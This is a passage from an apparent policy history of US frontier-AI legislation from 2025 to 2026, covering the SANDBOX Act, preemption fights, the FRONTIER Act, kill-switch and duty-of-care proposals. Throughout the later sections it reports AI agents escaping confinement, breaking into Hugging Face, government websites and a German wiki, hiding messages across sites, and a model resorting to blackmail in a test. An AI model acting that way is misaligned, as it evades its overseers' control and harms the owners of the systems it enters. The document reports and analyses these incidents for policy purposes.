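By the time S. 2938 reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had introduced his own AI bill, which would have loosened federal rules. He also still wanted Congress to override state rules. Over the next year, preemption failed in Congress once more and then returned, paired with federal safety duties for frontier developers. The main reason was probably that a bill outside budget reconciliation needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and few Democrats would give up state laws without getting something in return.

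### The SANDBOX Act and the defense bill

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that stood in the way of its AI product. It would have to explain how it would limit risks to health, safety and consumers. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

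The bill dealt only with federal regulations, so it would not have blocked any state law. It also did little for frontier developers, since hardly any federal rules applied specifically to their models after Trump revoked Biden's order. Makers of medical software or drones had more to gain. But Cruz presented the bill as the first step in a larger plan that included limits on state regulation.

In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to act. The defense bill passes every year, and the Byrd rule doesn't apply to it, so supporters would not have had to present preemption as a condition of spending. But they would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some prominent Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, also opposed preemption. In early December, House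 Majority Leader Steve Scalise acknowledged that the defense bill would not include it.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed his order on state AI laws on December 11. A president can't cancel a state law, so he directed federal agencies to take steps that might weaken such laws or discourage states from passing them. The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce. The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as existing law allowed, withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Cruz had tried to use the same broadband program to enforce the moratorium. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

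None of these steps directly blocked a state law. The task force would have to persuade judges, and a state could challenge the commission's authority on a subject Congress had not legislated on. Still, a legislature considering an AI law now had to weigh the cost of a federal lawsuit.

Trump also told his advisers to recommend legislation for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. He ruled out preempting state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The exemption for child safety suggests that the White House had learned from Marsha Blackburn's withdrawal of support for the moratorium compromise. The order did not exempt laws on frontier safety, although California had enacted one that September. In March 2026, the White House published its recommendation, which asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development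 of AI models. The House draft that followed in June proposed much the same limit on states.

### "Less Hype, More Help"

On March 3, 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care." The chair was Ted Budd, Republican of North Carolina. "Safety" here seems to have meant safer hospitals and workplaces. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) lists four witnesses:

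- Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, a health care company, said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year, and that AI tools were already catching some dangerous conditions.
- Damion Shelton, co-founder of Agility Robotics, warned that Chinese humanoid robots sent data to remote servers.
- Brittany Ng of Siemens Digital Industries Software reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime, and asked lawmakers to distinguish it from consumer AI.
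- Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution said the country had missed its goal of doubling AI research funding and asked for support for regional AI centers.

By this account, none of the four made severe harm from advanced AI a main subject. Giannikopoulos had a good argument for bringing AI into hospitals quickly, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should test if a frontier model can help with weapons. The Center for AI and Digital Policy again sent written comments asking for formal safety standards.

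Legis1 called the hearing the committee's clearest signal that this Congress meant to treat AI mainly as a way to speed up economic growth. One session of a subcommittee responsible for science and manufacturing is limited evidence for that. Maria Cantwell, the full committee's senior Democrat, was also working on testing. In 2026 she cosponsored S. 3952, a bill by Todd Young, Republican of Indiana, that would write CAISI into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

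S. 3952 would establish CAISI by law, much as the Future of AI Innovation Act would have done for the AI Safety Institute. The main benefit would be that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center. But developers could still decline to follow the standards.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined by two other Republicans and two other Democrats, released a much more ambitious text on June 4, 2026. It was a discussion draft, which members publish to gather comments before formally introducing a bill. Obernolte and Trahan had disagreed about the moratorium at a hearing just over a year earlier.

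The timing was good for a federal bill. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days earlier, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is 269 pages long, and much of it covers jobs, research and cybersecurity. The safety rules are in the first of its four titles.

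#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, as a result of a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
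- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which presumably exempts most military uses.

Loss of control thus appears as a separate danger, as it did in Biden's order but not in CAISI's 2025 task list. The thresholds exclude ordinary failures. The blackmail that Jack Clark described to the House China committee would fall under extortion, but a threat to one fictional executive would be far too small to meet them. A developer would have to judge whether such behavior in a test made a much larger harm foreseeable.

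#### Public safety frameworks

The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in S. 2938, and explicitly counts later fine-tuning. If the developer of such a model had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it would have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In the framework, the company would explain how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects the weights and how it decides whether to release the model. The framework would also have to cover risks from the company's internal use, which MIRI's post had identified as a gap in S. 2938.

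Companies with revenue above $50 million would have lighter duties. When they released a new frontier model, they would have to publish a report on its intended uses and any risk assessments. They would also have to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Reportable incidents would include theft of the model's weights, loss of control and failure of a safeguard.

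The companies would write their own frameworks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them over the past two years. A legal duty to follow the framework would make commitments harder to ignore, but a company could still revise its framework and publish a justification within 30 days. The Commerce Department could limit this freedom, because the draft lets it set thresholds and methods by regulation.

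#### Audits

Large developers would need a review twice a year from an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Checking both was a strength of the draft, because many audits cover only compliance, and a company can comply fully with a bad plan. Auditors would be entitled to see unredacted records and systems and to talk to staff.

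The standard for "good enough" is looser than it first appears. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, the test is:

anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage:

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

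An auditor could then approve the safeguards if the expected benefits exceeded $5 billion, as a leading model's might well do. Any workable standard has to allow some risk, and the wording lets an auditor give extra weight to a catastrophe. But the draft sets no upper limit on the probability of one and doesn't address the possibility that the company and its customers get most of the benefits while strangers bear much of the risk.

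The draft also does not expressly require a company to follow the auditor's advice. The company must report what action, "if any," it has taken, and can face fines for refusing an audit, denying access or misleading CAISI. ARI was therefore close to right when it wrote that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. CAISI's rules on "corrective action" might have filled the gap, depending on how CAISI wrote them.

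The draft would give auditors broad immunity from lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. Few firms might take the work without that protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity also gives auditors, who are hired and paid by developers, less reason to be strict. Instead of lawsuits, the draft relies on conflict-of-interest rules and CAISI's power to revoke licenses.

The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. In S. 2938, $1 million a day is the minimum.

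#### Three years of preemption

In return, the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws, court-made law on injuries and contracts, and rules on the use of AI after its release. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident and audit reports and sue under the federal law.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office describing the draft's effect on state laws. A California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content would lose their force. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," though Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

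The line between development and use is not always clear. A state rule requiring a developer to test a model before finishing its training regulates development. A rule against selling an untested model could count as regulating use, even though the developer would have to run the same tests. A court might have had to decide which category such a rule belonged to.

The preemption clause would expire after three years, along with the sections on frameworks and audits and the one establishing CAISI. These terms were much better for states than the ten-year moratorium, which had offered no federal rules. But preemption would begin on enactment, while companies would have up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. For much of that year, California could not have enforced its own law on safety plans, and no federal framework requirement would have replaced it. Audits would start after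 a year and take place twice a year, so there would be only four or five reports per company before the law expired.

#### Who opposed it

Safety groups, which had been a small part of the coalition against the moratorium, were among the first to object. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had begun advertising in Massachusetts that week to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

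Steinhauser's test shows a mismatch in the draft, which blocks state laws on the development of any AI model but applies its main federal duties only to the largest developers. For example, a state could not have regulated how a smaller company built a specialized biological model, and the federal rules might not have applied to that company either.

House Democrats' commission on AI also criticized the draft, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Trump administration was a possible obstacle from the other direction. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, but called it the best chance yet for significant federal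 action. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) said many observers expected it to fail. Industry was divided, and the trade group TechNet later called the draft a constructive starting point.

### The executive branch moves towards testing

Days before the draft came out, Trump had signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. He disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result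 a licensing system in practice. The description seems fair, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to regard the government's requests as optional. This system is also worse than most of the 2023 licensing proposals, because no law specified what companies had to show to get a model released.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers only frontier models and drops the earlier version's sections on jobs and research. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the sponsors had improved the bill with advice from researchers, experts and civil society groups.

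| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | New under secretary of commerce for AI security; no money authorized |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Audit of compliance | Twice a year, by a licensed auditor | Once a year, by a third party that needs no license |
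| Audit of adequacy | Twice a year, by a licensed auditor | At least twice a year, for very large developers only |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| Orders to stop using or developing a model | No special power | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws blocked | Laws on developing AI models | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
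| End date | Three years | None |

The bill defines very large developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that trained a powerful model before it had any customers could spend $20 billion and still not have to publish a framework, though it would have to report incidents.

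*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies, but the department may well need to lower the computing threshold as algorithms improve. The post also predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office." The worry is reasonable, because the bill creates the new under secretary in a single line among its definitions and authorizes fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

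A lack of funding could also delay the most useful audits, the adequacy assessments. Very large developers would not need one until at least a year after the department had licensed an auditor with room for new clients, and the requirement would never take effect if the department licensed no such auditor.

#### Faster reports and a new trigger

The shorter reporting deadline moved the bill from California's standard to New York's, judging by how The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the two state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the change. It also noted that three of the four types of critical incident require no actual harm, so the government might get a warning before an accident.

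One of these types is deception by a model to get around the company's controls, which the company must report if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. S. 2938 has a similar clause on "scheming." But the reporting requirement excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so Anthropic would not have had to report the blackmail experiment. The exception avoids discouraging such research, but it may leave companies to decide whether to disclose the results.

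#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has two stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
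2. The secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

A company could therefore lose a model for up to 135 days before the secretary had to justify a renewal. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day and, for willful violations, up to ten years in prison. Courts generally could not review an order until it became final. This is a lot of power for one official, but the secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and explain why. None of the other bills comes as close to giving a regulator the authority that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had wanted. Still, a company would not need permission before release, so the secretary would have to spot the danger in time.

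The section would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors introduced this clause three weeks after Anthropic's models returned, so it was probably a response to the use of export controls. It might not have prevented that episode, though, because the clause would not apply if officials said they were acting on another ground, such as the risk of a foreign government obtaining the model.

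#### Narrower preemption with no end date

The FRONTIER Act would leave most state laws on AI development in place, probably including California's law on training data. It would block only state requirements that developers address catastrophic risk through disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own agencies.

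But these three areas are the core of the state frontier safety laws. Illinois had just become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would probably keep that requirement from ever taking effect. California might argue that its law survives because the bill blocks only "new substantive obligations" and does not define "new." If a court rejected that argument, the state would again have to wait up to a year for the main federal duties to replace its own.

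Removing the end date would make both the safety rules and the override of state laws permanent. Companies could no longer wait for the safety rules to expire, but Congress would also lose a deadline for improving them. If the rules became outdated, states could respond only where the act still allowed state laws or after Congress amended it.

### How the bills compare

| Bill | Who tests | Voluntary or binding | Penalty | Effect on state law |
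|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | CAISI writes testing standards for others to use | Voluntary | None for ignoring the standards | None mentioned in Roll Call's summary |
| June draft | Developers, with licensed auditors checking their work | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Blocks laws on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with outside auditors checking their work | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Blocks state duties in three areas, with no end date |
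| S. 2938 | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Binding | At least $1 million a day | No preemption |

Of the four bills, only S. 2938 would have the government routinely test models itself. It requires more of developers on testing than the FRONTIER Act does and gives them no relief from state laws in return, which helps explain why it attracted little industry support. Its testers could not stop a model over a bad result, so combining its tests with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be stronger than either bill alone.

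### Wider support, but no markup by August

The narrower bill won over some groups that had disliked earlier proposals. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, who works for the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. The foundation had attacked the Energy Department program in Blackburn's draft. King liked the bill's use of licensed auditors because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon went out of date.

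*Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes an analysis by the consumer group, which wanted binding rules rather than "voluntary guardrails." Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now also endorsed the bill as imperfect but the strongest federal one to date, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. Cutting the whistleblower provision seems a poor choice, since much of the bill depends on companies reporting their own failures and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about one.

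The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action by late summer. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that on August 24 Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the Democratic sponsors, was pressing for a September markup. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after a July incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

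## Safety warnings and stalled bills, August to December 2026

House committees received the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, just after members of Congress had learned that AI systems had escaped control. AI agents running on OpenAI's models had worked together to break out of confinement and reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They then took over a German wiki for two months, as Stan reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). In September, six research groups said the agents had also passed messages through at least ten other websites that nobody had disclosed.

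The July 2026 incident, in which agents got into other people's systems, was a new kind of evidence for Congress. In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic had described a model that resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, but he stressed that nobody had seen such behavior in ordinary use. The Commerce Department had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which seemed to leave out loss of control, and the incident made that omission much harder to defend. But one incident can't show how often such escapes happen or how bad they could get, and there is no sign that this one caused harm on the scale that the House bills call catastrophic.

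### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On August 10, Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. Two went to OpenAI and Anthropic and contained 23 numbered questions between them, with answers due by August 24. Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) assigns all 23 to OpenAI in its headline, but the article divides them between the two letters. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI. They asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

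That question was well chosen, because shutting down a badly behaved model does little good if the model has already influenced its replacement. But the companies had no legal duty to reply to a letter from members of the minority.

The third letter went to House Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana. Casar and his colleagues wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to "answer questions under oath" at public hearings, and independent experts to testify about the dangers. They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what rules would prevent a repeat. They wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI development.

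Only Republicans could grant the request, because the minority can't convene a hearing or issue a subpoena. Johnson had already met privately with one of the executives, Sam Altman, who visited Washington in June and told Congress to fund testing rather than require approval of models. Stanciuc noted that Johnson called the meeting "very good" and "productive." Johnson then described the law he had in mind as a light-touch framework.

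### Warnings from company staff

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He also wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Several other current and former employees of the two companies voiced similar fears that week.

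The companies' own disclosures were stronger evidence than Coxon's resignation, since insiders can be sincere and still be wrong. The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic reported a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Lau and colleagues write that over the rest of the month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more cases of models breaking into or probing systems without permission. OpenAI's models had accessed American and Australian government websites. The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but that executives had put the release schedule first.

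Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded with an essay urging the industry to slow its development of more capable models, and promised outside evaluators embedded access to his company's systems. Altman promised the same access that day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar promise. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models on September 25, and three days later said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

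Ted Cruz could still cite Altman against government approval of models, as he could in 2025, because a company can slow down voluntarily without wanting a regulator to require it. But it had become difficult to dismiss severe risk as something only outsiders worried about.

### Briefings in place of hearings

The most prominent safety experts to address senators in September 2026 did so in private, whereas former insiders such as Helen Toner and William Saunders had warned senators at a public hearing two years earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to a one-hour briefing on September 16, as Curi first reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026).

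Sanders announced three speakers. Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution. Ajeya Cotra is an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

The briefing did take place. Cirrone's *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026), published three days later, describes it as bipartisan and reports Tegmark's view that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI." At least one Republican presumably came, but a private briefing leaves no official transcript or attendance list, so it is hard to say which senators heard the speakers. The evidence that Hinton and Cotra attended also comes mainly from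 the advance announcement.

The panel may well have been more useful to the senators who came than most of the 2025 hearings. Cotra could explain an incident at a company she didn't work for, whereas members of the House China committee had relied on an Anthropic employee to explain a test of Anthropic's own model. But nobody outside the room could check what the speakers said, and senators had no published testimony to cite in a debate.

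The House session of September 23 was most likely informal rather than a hearing called by the majority. Revell's *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (2026) calls it a "House hearing" led by Ro Khanna of California, but Khanna is a Democrat, so he did not chair a committee, and the House had been due to leave for its recess six days before. The speaker, Miriam Vogel, runs EqualAI, which promotes responsible AI governance. She described simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises, and argued that companies should manage the risks at every stage from design to use. This was fairly close to safety testimony, but Vogel is a lawyer and policy expert rather than a scientist.

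There is no sign that any committee's majority called a safety scientist to testify at a formal hearing between August and early December, even though AI agents were breaking into government websites during those months. The main scientific discussion on Capitol Hill was a private one-hour session organized by a senator from the minority party. By contrast, senators had called their first big AI hearing in May 2023, about six months after the release of a chatbot.

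Merve Hickok was the minority witness at Nancy Mace's first AI hearing in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that secrecy helped kill the AI bills of that Congress, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. They recall that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators in 2023. Technology executives had extraordinary access, and the Senate released no full account of the discussions. The eventual report emphasized funding and had little on guardrails.

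The case for open hearings is good, but the last argument is weaker. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley held six public hearings in the same period, with plenty of press coverage, and their licensing proposal did no better than anything that came out of the forums. Public testimony lets people see what experts told Congress, but a committee chair can still decline to schedule a vote.

### Why the House left without a vote

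On September 16, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. "The American people need action, not vacation," said Sam Liccardo of California, an organizer, in a statement quoted in Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026). At a press conference the same day, four Democratic members of the House AI Caucus each said that voluntary self-audits by developers were not enough. Lori Trahan, one of the four, said the proposals were ready and only the willpower was missing. Johnson signaled that the recess would go ahead. Suhas Subramanyam had hoped for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, but the schedule left almost no time for one.

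Johnson opposed legislating because he thought the industry's warnings about the end of humanity were overstated and the companies could manage the problem themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thought the companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that Congress must not impose a moratorium on AI development, because the country would "lose our edge to China." In a CNN interview two days earlier, he had said Congress should not smother American innovation with burdensome rules.

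Neither of the main bills before Congress, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, would stop AI development in general, so the objection to a moratorium did not apply to them. PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Sanders and Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, but that announcement came eight days after Johnson's remarks.

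Self-regulation also had two practical problems. Competitors might overtake a company that slowed down alone, so each company had a reason to wait for the others. An agreement to slow down together might be illegal. By September 19, four subscribers to AI services had filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had violated antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit might fail, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk. A federal safety rule that applied to every large developer would reduce both problems.

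President Trump went further than Johnson, writing on social media on September 14 that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and comparing it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. In the post, which Solender linked to, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. He predicted that AI and data centers would do more for economic development than oil, gold or even the internet.

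Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." Rozen thought this suggested that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

The claim about existing power has some support, since the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June. But those controls served another purpose and gave developers no safety standard to meet. Criminal law is also a poor tool for preventing a catastrophe, since prosecutors normally act after the harm. The executives' willingness to accept costly rules could mean they wanted to shut out competitors, as JD Vance had suggested in Paris, or that they were truly frightened, but it doesn't show that the danger is a hoax.

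Republican Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state laws, disagreed with the president and rejected the word "hoax." He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, in something like a Manhattan Project, and Congress then to write some of them into law. But several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's post.

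### S. 2938 and the kill switch bill

Hawley and Blumenthal saw the incidents as a chance to revive S. 2938, their bill for mandatory testing by the Energy Department. In a mid-September letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's cyber infrastructure. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added, according to Solender. Loss of control, which neither senator had mentioned when they announced the bill a year before, became their main argument after July 2026.

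A floor vote would have let them avoid Cruz's committee, where the bill had sat for a year. Hawley made a modest case to his own party, saying it was good that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. That understates a bill with fines of at least $1 million a day, but it was a sensible way to approach Republicans who did not want to oppose the president. There is no sign that either chamber's leaders agreed to a vote.

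In the House, Ted Lieu, Democrat of California, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican of Texas, promoted a different bill, which they had unveiled in July on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Their bill would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" that a person could activate, and would give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order model shutdowns. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) described it as a response to the OpenAI incident.

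Stuart Russell had asked senators for a mandatory kill switch in 2023, and Moran had questioned witnesses about self-improving AI at the China committee's 2025 hearing. So the testimony may have had some influence, though the July incident is a more obvious cause.

A kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI's agents held the German wiki for two months, and in September outside researchers were still finding other sites the agents had used. A switch would also work much better on a model running in its developer's data center than on a copy that had reached other computers. The bill would therefore complement testing and incident reports rather than replace them.

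### The Senate talks on a duty of care

The most important negotiations took place in the Senate. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, Democrat of Minnesota. It built on the bill that Thune and Klobuchar had steered through committee in 2024. The text was not public, and most of what outsiders knew about it came from aides and lobbyists.

According to two of them, the negotiators were considering a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. As Rozen described how it might work, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking such steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. If the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their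 own laws on certain risks from AI models.

Under a duty of care, what counts as reasonable can change as models and methods improve, so Congress would not have to rewrite the law each time, as it might with a fixed list of requirements. But nobody can say in advance what the law requires, and Reuters could not determine what the negotiators meant by "reasonable." A developer could meet the standard by being no more careless than its competitors if the word meant following the industry's usual practice, but the duty could be very demanding if it meant doing what an independent expert would advise.

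Even so, Cruz was discussing such a bill, although in 2024 he had called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical." Thune disagreed that any law would help China. He told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race."

The talks stalled within weeks. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported on September 11 that senators disagreed over how far to go, and that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns publicly. She was not one of the negotiators but had given them feedback. She opposed a light-touch law and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not see a solution that would get a vote in the time available.

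*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 29 the talks were "at a standstill" and the Commerce Committee would take no action before the election. Cruz, who said he was frustrated, told Everett and Gold, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

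Cruz's explanation is true but explains little. Most likely, the two sides could not agree on how strong a federal standard had to be before states gave up their own laws, which had also been the main dispute over the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The president's opposition made a deal less attractive, because Democrats would have had to accept preemption for a bill Trump might veto, and Republicans would have had to defy him weeks before an election. Democrats who expected to win seats also had some reason to wait, though no direct evidence shows that this held up the talks.

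### September 29

Later that day, Mark Warner, Democrat of Virginia, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill at once by unanimous consent. The bill was so new that it did not yet have a number. Warner told senators he had "pared down" the request as far as possible, and that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

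- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

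The 45 days would have been longer and firmer than the terms of Trump's June order, which let developers volunteer access up to 30 days before release. The ordinary deadline for incident reports was a month, much looser than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. That is a long time for the government not to know about an escaped agent that has not yet threatened national security, especially since such a threat may be hard to recognize at first.

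Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who had distanced himself from pre-approval in 2025, cosponsored the bill. He now asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily regulate themselves rather than maximize their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey also supported Warner, citing the incidents that companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

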